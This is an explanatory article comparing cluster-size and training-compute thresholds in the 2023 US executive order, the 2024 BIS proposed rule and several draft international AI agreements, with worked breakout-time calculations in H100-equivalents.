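# Cluster-size declaration thresholds in draft international AI agreements

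## What a cluster threshold is and how it is measured

A cluster-size declaration threshold is the amount of AI computing hardware that anyone may keep in one cluster before a law or international agreement requires them to register it with an authority and accept monitoring. No international agreement of this kind is in force, but several drafts exist, and their figures differ widely. The threshold was about 100,000 leading chips in a 2023 American rule and is eight in a 2025 book. A threshold near the top of that range affects only very large data centres, while one near the bottom would reach university departments and small companies. The figures differ mostly because some drafters worry about the biggest training runs and others about any serious AI research that goes unmonitored.

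### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to high-end data-centre chips, which excludes gaming graphics cards. Any threshold needs a distinction like this because gaming cards do much the same arithmetic, only more slowly. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, a thousand would cost about $31 million.

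A training run produces an AI model, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the chips repeatedly pass data through the model and correct the weights a little each time. The computation this takes depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how often the developers reuse that data. A cluster's size therefore puts an upper limit on what its owner could train in a given time. The same chips can also run the finished model for its users, which engineers call inference, so inspectors would need other means to find out whether the owner trains anything at all.

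A cluster is a set of AI chips that are in one place or networked to work on one task. Owners usually put a cluster's chips in one building because sending intermediate results over long distances slows the work.

### Why drafters regulate hardware

These drafts limit hardware, although the concern behind them is AI models, which are software. Sastry and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that chips are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and a person who shares them still has them. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to deliver them, and authorities can count them and add up their speed. Large-scale AI work often requires thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Very few companies control the key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication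 and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a regulator has few companies to oversee.

The point about detection applies to a facility with thousands of chips and a power supply to match, but much less to a rack in an office. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale AI computing from such controls, and they treat threats to personal privacy as one of the approach's main risks. They also concede that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little computation. The point about production holds up better for small quantities, since an authority can count new chips as they leave the factory, whoever buys them. But a drafter who wants a very low threshold has to explain how anyone would find the chips that left before the counting began.

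### Two kinds of limit and the formula that links them

Drafts of this kind contain two different limits, with easily confused units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second.

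A training threshold applies to the total computation used in a training run. Under the MIRI draft, developers may carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are forbidden. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its model R1 and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, which would put both above the draft's limit.

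A declaration threshold applies to a cluster's computing speed, which drafters can express in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) or in H100-equivalents. The American rule of 2023 set its threshold at 10^20 FLOP/s, while the MIRI draft sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100 chip, about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two.

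One formula connects the two limits:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate the cost of training runs.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a combined top speed of 1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14, or 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 50% utilization, it runs at about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 10^24 / (4.9 × 10^17), or about two million seconds, which is a little over 23 days. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes the same cluster under six hours.

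| Size of the training run | 1,000 H100s, 16-bit | 1,000 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins in the MIRI draft) | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban begins in the MIRI draft) | 23 days | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP (about the scale of gpt-oss-120B) | 117 days | 59 days |

The accuracy of the estimated run time depends on the assumed utilization. At 35% instead of 50%, the run of 10^24 FLOP takes 33 days. Utilization depends on the operator's software and skill, and nobody can determine it from the hardware alone, so it makes sense to define a declaration threshold by top speed and use utilization only to calculate where to set it.

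Drafters can also run the formula backwards. To ensure that no undeclared cluster completes 10^24 FLOP in less than a year, they would have to set the threshold at about 64 H100s, assuming 50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. If a month were enough, the threshold could rise to nearly 800. A declaration threshold therefore always includes a judgement, stated or not, about how long a hidden cluster may run before somebody finds it. It also has to account for runs that stay hidden longer than expected, because a small cluster can reach the same total if it runs for long enough.

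### Unit, number format and the edge of a cluster

A threshold of "1,000 chips" would be simple to check, but it would allow more computation every few years because each new generation of chips does more per unit. Measuring in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents avoids this problem. However, these units measure only speed and leave out the fast memory attached to the chips, which limits how large a model a cluster can hold.

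A chip's speed depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8 bits, and an H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. A threshold of "10^20 FLOP/s" with no stated format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two, since it corresponds to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 51,000 in 8-bit. This matters because developers can also train in 8-bit arithmetic, as the cost estimates in Scher and colleagues assume. The H100-equivalent used here removes the ambiguity by fixing the format at 16 bits. But a manufacturer could then design a chip that is slow in 16-bit arithmetic and fast in 8-bit, which would barely count toward the threshold while remaining quite useful for training. A drafter could respond by rating every chip at its fastest format, but the H100 reference speed would then also have to be the 8-bit figure, or every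 H100 would count as two.

The harder drafting problem is defining when separate machines make up one cluster. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of computing that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. That definition suits a research paper, but an inspector needs something to check, and each obvious test has a weakness. If the test is location, an owner can spread the chips over several buildings and connect them, with some loss of efficiency. If the test is the network connection, the inspector has to examine cables and switches, and the owner can connect the machines after the visit. An ownership test would count a company's unconnected chips in different offices as one cluster, but miss a group of friendly companies that each stay just below the limit. Commercial data centres complicate matters further, because many customers may have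 chips in the same building and each may rent chips in several buildings.

This definition matters more when the threshold is lower. Someone hiding 100,000 chips in groups below a limit of 1,000 needs more than a hundred sites, but someone hiding 100 chips in groups below a limit of 16 needs seven rooms.

### Declaring, monitoring and prohibiting

An agreement can attach very different duties to the same threshold. To declare a cluster, its owner tells an authority what hardware exists, where it is and who controls it. An international register of AI chips, an option that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would work this way. Monitoring goes further and covers what the chips do. In the MIRI draft, this starts with establishing whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, and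 that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later reduce the number of inspections.

A prohibition can apply to an activity, as with the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, or to a holding, as with the sixteen-chip limit in the same draft. The chip limit forbids larger concentrations only outside monitored facilities, so owners with 10,000 chips may keep them if they admit the monitors. Sastry and colleagues describe a more drastic variant, in which manufacturers would build limits into the connections between chips so that nobody could assemble a large cluster.

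The MIRI draft sets a cluster limit mainly to make its training limits enforceable. A training run leaves no object that an inspector could count, so a regulator can detect one only by monitoring the chips it runs on, which requires knowing where those chips are. A declaration threshold without monitoring would give the regulator little more than a map of computing power. That could still be useful, and it would be much less burdensome for owners, who would only have to fill in a form and would not have to admit inspectors who might see things they want to keep private.

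### The official position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have put a cluster size into an international text. The closest candidates are the understandings between the United States and China, which do not mention hardware limits. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September. On AI, the two sides agreed on a dialogue about risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents. This arrangement plainly needs a threshold for which incidents to report, but the public statements do not supply one, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Xi met Donald Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for better coordination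 on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) on 30 November, has no chip or cluster figure either. It calls for human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain wants it agreed during its G20 presidency in 2027.

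That same month, American policy towards China treated chips as goods to withhold. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's remark that NVIDIA's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access further, including to chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Export controls of this kind already require officials to rate chips and ask who uses them, which is some of the groundwork for a declaration system. But the controls are one-sided, whereas a declaration threshold would require the United States to open its own clusters to inspection as well. The published accounts of the September and November talks do not indicate that either government has offered that. Trump and Xi are due to meet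 again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the Prime Minister's Office has promised that Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before then.

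## The American reporting rule of 2023

The United States set the first official threshold for the size of an AI cluster. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required people and companies under American law to report large clusters to the Commerce Department. The reports went only to the American government, but the rule is still the natural benchmark for the international drafts because a government put it into force. MIRI's sixteen-chip limit is about 6,300 times lower than the American threshold.

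### The test in the order

Section 4.2 of the order covers companies, individuals and any other organization that acquires, develops or possesses a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They have to report that the cluster exists, where it is and how much computing power it has. A cluster counts if it meets three conditions:

- The machines are in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects them "transitively".
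- Their theoretical maximum speed for AI training is 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

"Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even if no cable connects them directly. Without that word, an owner could have argued that a hall with 100,000 chips was thousands of small clusters. The location condition has the usual weakness that an owner can avoid reporting by splitting the chips between two buildings, each below 10^20.

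The order does not specify a number format, so the threshold could be about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,500 at 8-bit. Since the order refers to the theoretical maximum and includes integer operations, a cautious owner would probably have used the lower figure. At about $31,000 per chip, 50,500 H100s would cost close to $1.6 billion.

The order also has a training threshold. Developers must report any model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train, and a cluster exactly at the declaration threshold gets there quickly:

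10^26 operations / 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

That assumes full speed. At 50% utilization, the run takes 23 days, so the owner of such a cluster could complete a reportable training run within a month.

At the same utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 26,000 H100s need about 90 days for 10^26 operations, and 6,400 need a year. Neither cluster would have been large enough to report. The order addresses this gap by requiring developers to report the training run itself, whatever hardware they use, but this works only if they are honest. The gap is wider for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order lowers their training threshold to 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s could reach in 23 days, but sets no lower cluster threshold for them.

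### The proposed rule of September 2024

The figures in the order were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones, which the Secretary then had to keep up to date. The work went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful general-purpose models, so the survey may have missed firms that owned large clusters only to rent them out. In September, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required regular reporting.

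| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Network | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | a single data centre | no condition |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | 10^26 operations, with biological models left to a separate survey |

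Some of the changes made the speed figure more precise. BIS excluded the higher speeds that chipmakers often advertise for "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip calculations involving zeros. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Each of these points can change the figure by a factor of two, as can the number format, which BIS left open.

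Removing the location condition would have widened the rule, since an owner could no longer avoid reporting simply by using two buildings. However, the discussion section of the proposal refers to "networking" and the draft regulation to "data center networking", so an owner could argue that a cable between two sites does not count. Raising the network speed would have narrowed the rule by exempting clusters of any size whose links ran at 300 Gbit/s or less. BIS did not explain this change. One plausible reason is that H100 systems usually have 400 Gbit/s links and the previous generation 200, so the new figure would have singled out the newer clusters.

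Companies would have had to notify BIS by email every quarter of any cluster or training run above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The draft regulation lists topics that the questions must cover, and all of the specific ones concern models: how the company trains them, who holds the weights and how they performed in safety tests. The list omits cluster location and computing power, although the order explicitly requires companies to report both. BIS could have added them, but it seems to have been much more interested in the models than in the hardware.

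The proposal did not include inspections either. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the President to inspect premises and request information, but BIS used only the power to request information. A company that failed to report a cluster would have broken the rule, but the rule would not have helped BIS detect the violation.

BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The range included zero even though BIS had already carried out its survey. BIS also noted that the training threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The rule was therefore a precaution against the next generation of models and would have required little or nothing of anyone else. BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as AI advanced,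 but added that future updates might limit the increase, which implies that it was prepared to raise the thresholds to keep the group small.

### The missing reason for 10^20

Neither section 4.2 of the order nor the proposed rule explains why the cluster threshold is 10^20 rather than, say, 10^19. The proposed rule does explain why officials wanted the information. It says military suppliers would increasingly depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, whether the models were reliable and secure against cyberattack, and whether adversaries could misuse them. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, quotes an official statement that similarly refers to keeping pace with AI for the sake of national defence.

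These reasons for having a register of large clusters would support a threshold of 10,000 chips about as well as one of 100,000. The drafters may have started from the training threshold and looked for a cluster that could reach it in a couple of weeks, but this is a guess based on how neatly the two round numbers fit together. BIS discussed the level only in terms of the burden on industry, certifying that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses because they do not usually have access to this much computing power. This makes 10^20 a weak precedent for an international agreement. It shows what one government was willing to ask of its largest companies, but not how much computing is dangerous.

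### What commenters objected to

Industry groups objected mostly to the paperwork rather than the threshold. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called quarterly reports unjustified and asked for annual ones. The technology trade association CCIA, in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), asked for one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer questions. BIS had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which CCIA called a vast underestimate without offering its own figure. Spread over 15 companies, the BIS estimate comes to 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of work for one person. Even several times as many hours would be a small expense for the owner of a billion-dollar cluster, but the same paperwork would be a far greater burden on a university department if a lower threshold covered it.

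CCIA's concern about secrecy is harder to dismiss. The reports would have described some of the most valuable hardware and software in the world, and BIS proposed to collect them by email. CCIA asked for a secure method of submission, a limit on the data collected and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests, even though companies would have been reporting to their own government. An international register would have to offer at least as much protection, because owners would have more reason to distrust the recipient.

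CCIA also pointed out that the draft did not make clear what a company had to report to BIS about a cluster that it had already reported and was still running. The proposal's introduction says that companies must keep filing for as long as they meet the reporting requirements, but the draft regulation applies the duty to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster and does not mention continuing to have one. On a literal reading, a company that bought a cluster and conducted no reportable training runs could confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, and then stop. The cluster would disappear from the reports after about two years while still in operation. CCIA wanted a light requirement to confirm that a reported cluster was still running, which would also have produced a better register.

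The most direct criticism of the thresholds themselves came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that fixed amounts of computation are a poor guide to risk and that BIS should use performance-based thresholds that change as AI does. This objection is reasonable for the training threshold, since a finished model can be tested, but much weaker for the cluster threshold. The only performance that can be tested in a new cluster is its speed, and a government that waits for the model will learn about the hardware too late to monitor the training.

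The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted BIS to go further. Its *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* called for a registry of chip aggregations, with verification standards that would tighten over time. These could eventually include mechanisms on the chips to verify their location and use, letting BIS cross-check what companies told it. Of the changes commenters proposed, this would have brought the rule closest to the monitoring in the later international drafts.

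### Revocation and what came after

Donald Trump's administration revoked the order on its first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. BIS had not issued a final rule by then and does not appear to have issued one since. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports and the interim thresholds, which existed only in the order. It did not affect the Defense Production Act or BIS's powers under that law, which came from an earlier order. The department could therefore have tried to revive the survey under those powers, but the existing proposal had lost its purpose because it was written to carry out the revoked order.

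The cluster test also appeared in a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced in December 2024. The bill would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department. Its definition of a "covered data center" uses the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second and requires the machines to be in one place. The definition mentions the 100 Gbit/s network only as an example of what it includes, so slower links would not have exempted a data center. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later.

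Federal proposals since then have mostly dealt with models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) keeps the training threshold of 10^26 operations and adds tests for a developer's revenue and AI spending, but its definitions contain no cluster test. Officials could raise the training threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller runs dangerous. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines the models it covers by what they can do rather than by a fixed amount of computation, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 sets up voluntary cooperation with developers and rules out mandatory licensing of models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as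 House votes on data center costs*, reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

One recent bill would bring back mandatory reporting for large facilities, but for environmental reasons. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House proposal from November that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50 megawatts could supply at most about 71,000 of them, and fewer if some of the power goes to cooling. The threshold would be somewhat below the order's 101,000. An outsider can also check a facility's power more easily than its computing speed.

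The only federal cluster figure to take effect since the revocation is in a November 2026 export rule that tightened limits on Chinese access to rented chips. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the measure avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 order. The limit equals about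 760 H100s, less than 1/130 of the order's threshold.

The export rule also adds up the computing in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as one, so customers cannot avoid the rule by spreading their use over several buildings. On both points it is better drafted than the 2023 test, and an international agreement could borrow from it. But it counts only the computing that certain foreign customers receive, not what the owner has. An American company with 100,000 H100s in Texas and no such customers does not have to declare them under this rule, and as of early December 2026 no other federal rule appears to require it either.

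## Proposals from ControlAI, Anthony Aguirre and PauseAI

The United States no longer has its own reporting rule, so it offers little for an international agreement to build on. Most people who have drafted such an agreement start by choosing which training runs to ban or supervise, then look for hardware rules to enforce the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals from 2023 onwards, takes the same approach and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. The two proposals below that specify a cluster size for licensing set it at about 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, far below the former American threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s and well above MIRI's threshold of sixteen chips.

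### A treaty draft without a cluster size

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early treaty text by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. Miotti proposed that states ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, for civilian or military use. Developers of systems that take between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as information security rules and outside audits. MIRI chose the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling two years later.

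For hardware, the draft would only require each government to report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. Miotti defines nine terms at the start of the treaty, but "large concentrations" is not one of them. "Advanced hardware" is defined as chips that can be used to build a system above 10^21 FLOP. This excludes very little, because a single H100 at 50% utilization reaches that total in 23 days. The meaning of "large" therefore determines both what governments must report and which secret facilities the monitoring must be able to detect. Without a definition, a government caught with 500 undeclared chips could argue that they were not a large concentration.

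The treaty's own ceiling suggests that a sensible definition of the word would be in the tens or hundreds of chips, since 64 H100s can reach the ceiling in a year and about 800 can reach it in a month. The American figure would be too high to be useful here, because a cluster of that size can reach the ceiling in less than six hours.

The draft's definition of FLOP is also weak. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, but developers of large models do most of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, the definition would count very little of the computation in a modern training run. A review conference could fix this at one of its yearly meetings.

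### The training limits and the reasons for them

Miotti is also the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024. The plan's first phase is meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence (AI vastly more powerful than humans) for 20 years. National regulators would license the most powerful models, and international institutions would later keep rival governments from abandoning the plan. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the plan's April 2025 edition with seven other proposals. It lists the plan as requiring a license for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and banning those above 10^27.

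That ban's threshold, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times higher than the one Miotti proposed in 2023. A likely reason is that developers had already passed 10^24 FLOP, so the old threshold would have outlawed models that millions of people were using. It is easier to persuade governments to forgo future models than to withdraw existing ones.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes the same two training figures in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues for stopping AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, while allowing powerful tools that lack the full combination. In the appendix, he suggests that the American government begin by asking companies to halt any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would also cover foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. Within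 about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP with an American agency.

*Keep the Future Human* presents these numbers as one example of how to set the caps. Aguirre wants one cap on training, to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and another on operation, to keep it from working too fast. This is a reason to have two caps, but it does not settle whether the training cap should be 10^26, 10^27 or 10^28.

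The third proposal is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), better known by its subtitle. One of its eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, and most of the others are independent. The paper describes ways to stop training runs above a critical threshold. It measures the threshold in computation because that is objective, is already used in European and American rules, and lets a regulator step in before a dangerous model exists. It rejects testing the models themselves as the main trigger because nobody can write tests for failures they haven't anticipated.

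Al Ramiah and colleagues point to 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often use for an initial ceiling. This is an argument from precedent and gives little evidence of where danger begins. They are more careful about how the limit should change. Because better methods will let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, they want an expert panel that can revise the limit quickly. The panel would watch for models that match an earlier level of performance with less computation and lower the threshold accordingly, with a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. This instruction is easier to apply than a promise to review the figure every year.

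No one, including these authors, can show how much computation a dangerous model would take. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats that uncertainty as a reason to set the ban conservatively, at 10^24 FLOP. Setting it at 10^27 FLOP means assuming that models trained with up to a thousand times more computation are safe enough to allow under licence.

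### From a training limit to a hardware rule

The proposals differ more in their hardware rules than in their training limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for computing above 10^17 FLOP/s and forbids anything above 10^19 FLOP/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, these thresholds equal 101 and about 10,100 H100s, which would cost roughly $3 million and $300 million respectively. The upper threshold is much more radical, because leading AI companies already run clusters many times larger and would have to break them up even if they trained nothing forbidden on them. The plan also requires owners to report how they use their computing and cloud companies to check their customers' identities, and it includes a register of chip locations and on-site inspectors.

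Koopmanschap and Barten's table lists Aguirre's proposal as having a licensing threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,010 H100s, and a strict limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. The table needs a correction because *Keep the Future Human* applies the 10^20 limit only to inference. It limits how fast a system may run and does not restrict how many chips someone may own. A company with 500,000 H100s could comply by running several systems side by side, each below the limit, whereas a ban on clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s would force it to split the hardware.

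Aguirre proposes automating much of the reporting. Hardware would send its usage figures to its custodian and to an international agency, which could lower or raise the limit. *Keep the Future Human* also describes a "governor", an authority whose permission a chip needs to keep working. The governor could approve a fixed amount of training or inference and then require a new request, so it could switch a model off by withholding the next approval. With a system like this in every chip, the declaration threshold would matter less, because the agency would also receive data from small clusters. But chips without such features are already in use around the world, and an agency would still depend on owners to declare them.

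*Building the Pause Button* does not propose its own cluster-size threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 FLOP/s only as an example from other proposals, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the entry blank. *Building the Pause Button* relies on tracking chips from the factory onwards, through a global registry, custody records for each transfer, identity checks on buyers and location checks after sale. It deliberately keeps the trigger simple, using memory and the speed of connections between chips only for secondary checks, though it acknowledges that both affect what a cluster can train.

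Still, they need a number. They suggest hardware that shuts down automatically when a cluster exceeds "a given threshold", and chips that connect only in fixed groups, and an engineer building either one has to know how large a group to allow. The 10^20 FLOP/s figure would be a poor choice, because a cluster of that speed completes their 10^25 FLOP in 56 hours at 50% utilization. If they wanted a hidden cluster to take at least a year to reach that total, they would have to cap clusters at about 640 H100s.

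### The figures side by side

The table also includes the American order and MIRI's draft for comparison. "Supervision" covers registration, licensing and monitoring, which place quite different burdens on an owner. All conversions use the H100's 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Training: supervision above | Training: ban above | Hardware: supervision above | Hardware: ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
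| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | "large concentrations", no figure | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (101 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,010 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s), for running AI only |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| American order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | none | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) | none |
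| MIRI's draft, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | none inside monitored facilities |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who record 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit. The paper's own chapter on thresholds instead describes 10^25 as a figure that triggers "higher scrutiny" in regulatory proposals. The strict reading seems more likely, because Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and presumably knows what the group meant, and a pause button that only led to more scrutiny would make little sense. A government that wanted to adopt the proposal would still need to confirm that 10^25 is meant as a limit.

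### Breakout time

A drafter who uses the run-time formula to work back from a training limit to a cluster size has to consider breakout time, which is how long a cheater would need to pass the limit with a cluster of a given speed. Arms control experts use the term in the nuclear case for the time a country would take to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to break its commitments.

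*A Narrow Path* makes a good example because it has a limit of each kind at two levels. A cluster at its maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s would reach the banned 10^27 FLOP in

10^27 FLOP / 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

at full speed, and in 6.3 years at 50% utilization. Inspectors who came only once a year would have six chances to notice. The licensing figures have the same ratio, since 10^25 divided by 10^17 is also 10^8 seconds. An owner who stayed just below the hardware line would therefore need more than six years to complete a run that requires a licence.

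Aguirre's licensing figures give 10^7 seconds, or 116 days at full speed, and those in the American order give 10^6 seconds. *A Narrow Path* allows ten times as much warning as Aguirre and a hundred times as much as the order. The ratio is the same at both of its levels, which suggests that its drafters chose the hardware figures with a particular time in mind, though such matches often occur by chance when every number is a power of ten.

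The next table gives breakout times at 50% utilization for all the speeds in these proposals, assuming the owner uses the whole cluster for one training run.

| Cluster speed | H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | 6.3 years | 634 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 | 231 days | 63 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 2.3 days | 231 days |

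An owner could halve these times by training in 8-bit arithmetic on chips that the agency rated at 16 bits. More importantly, someone prepared to break the training limit will probably break the cluster limit as well. Seven clusters at the *Narrow Path* maximum, linked without loss of speed, would pass 10^27 FLOP in 11 months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year would take more than 600 unlicensed clusters of 101 H100s, which is hardly practical. But seven such clusters, with about $22 million worth of chips in total, could pass 10^25 FLOP in 11 months, and a run of that size is supposed to need a licence.

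The arithmetic also assumes that the cheater starts from nothing, whereas a real team could download a published model and continue training it. A team with 1,010 H100s would need 231 days to train a model with 10^25 FLOP from scratch, but only about 116 days if it continued from gpt-oss-120B, on which OpenAI had already spent about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The LessWrong essay *AI Breakout Time* bases its definition on this possibility. It argues that a threshold should guarantee a minimum time in which even a skilled and well-funded team could get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI, and that regulators should be able to lower the threshold at short notice.

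An agreement can deal with this by regulating changes to existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten note that *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little computation it takes. They record no such rule in Aguirre's proposal or in *Building the Pause Button*.

Better training methods shorten breakout time in much the same way. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability to a tenth, the owner of a 10,100-chip cluster could match a 10^27 FLOP run with 10^26 FLOP, in 231 days instead of 6.3 years. The broader definition of breakout time accounts for this and is closer to the actual concern, but nobody can calculate it because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes. Time to a fixed number of FLOP is a cruder measure, but an inspector can work it out from a list of chips. It is probably most practical to set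 the threshold using the cruder measure and leave several years of slack for everything it misses.

### What the higher lines leave uncovered

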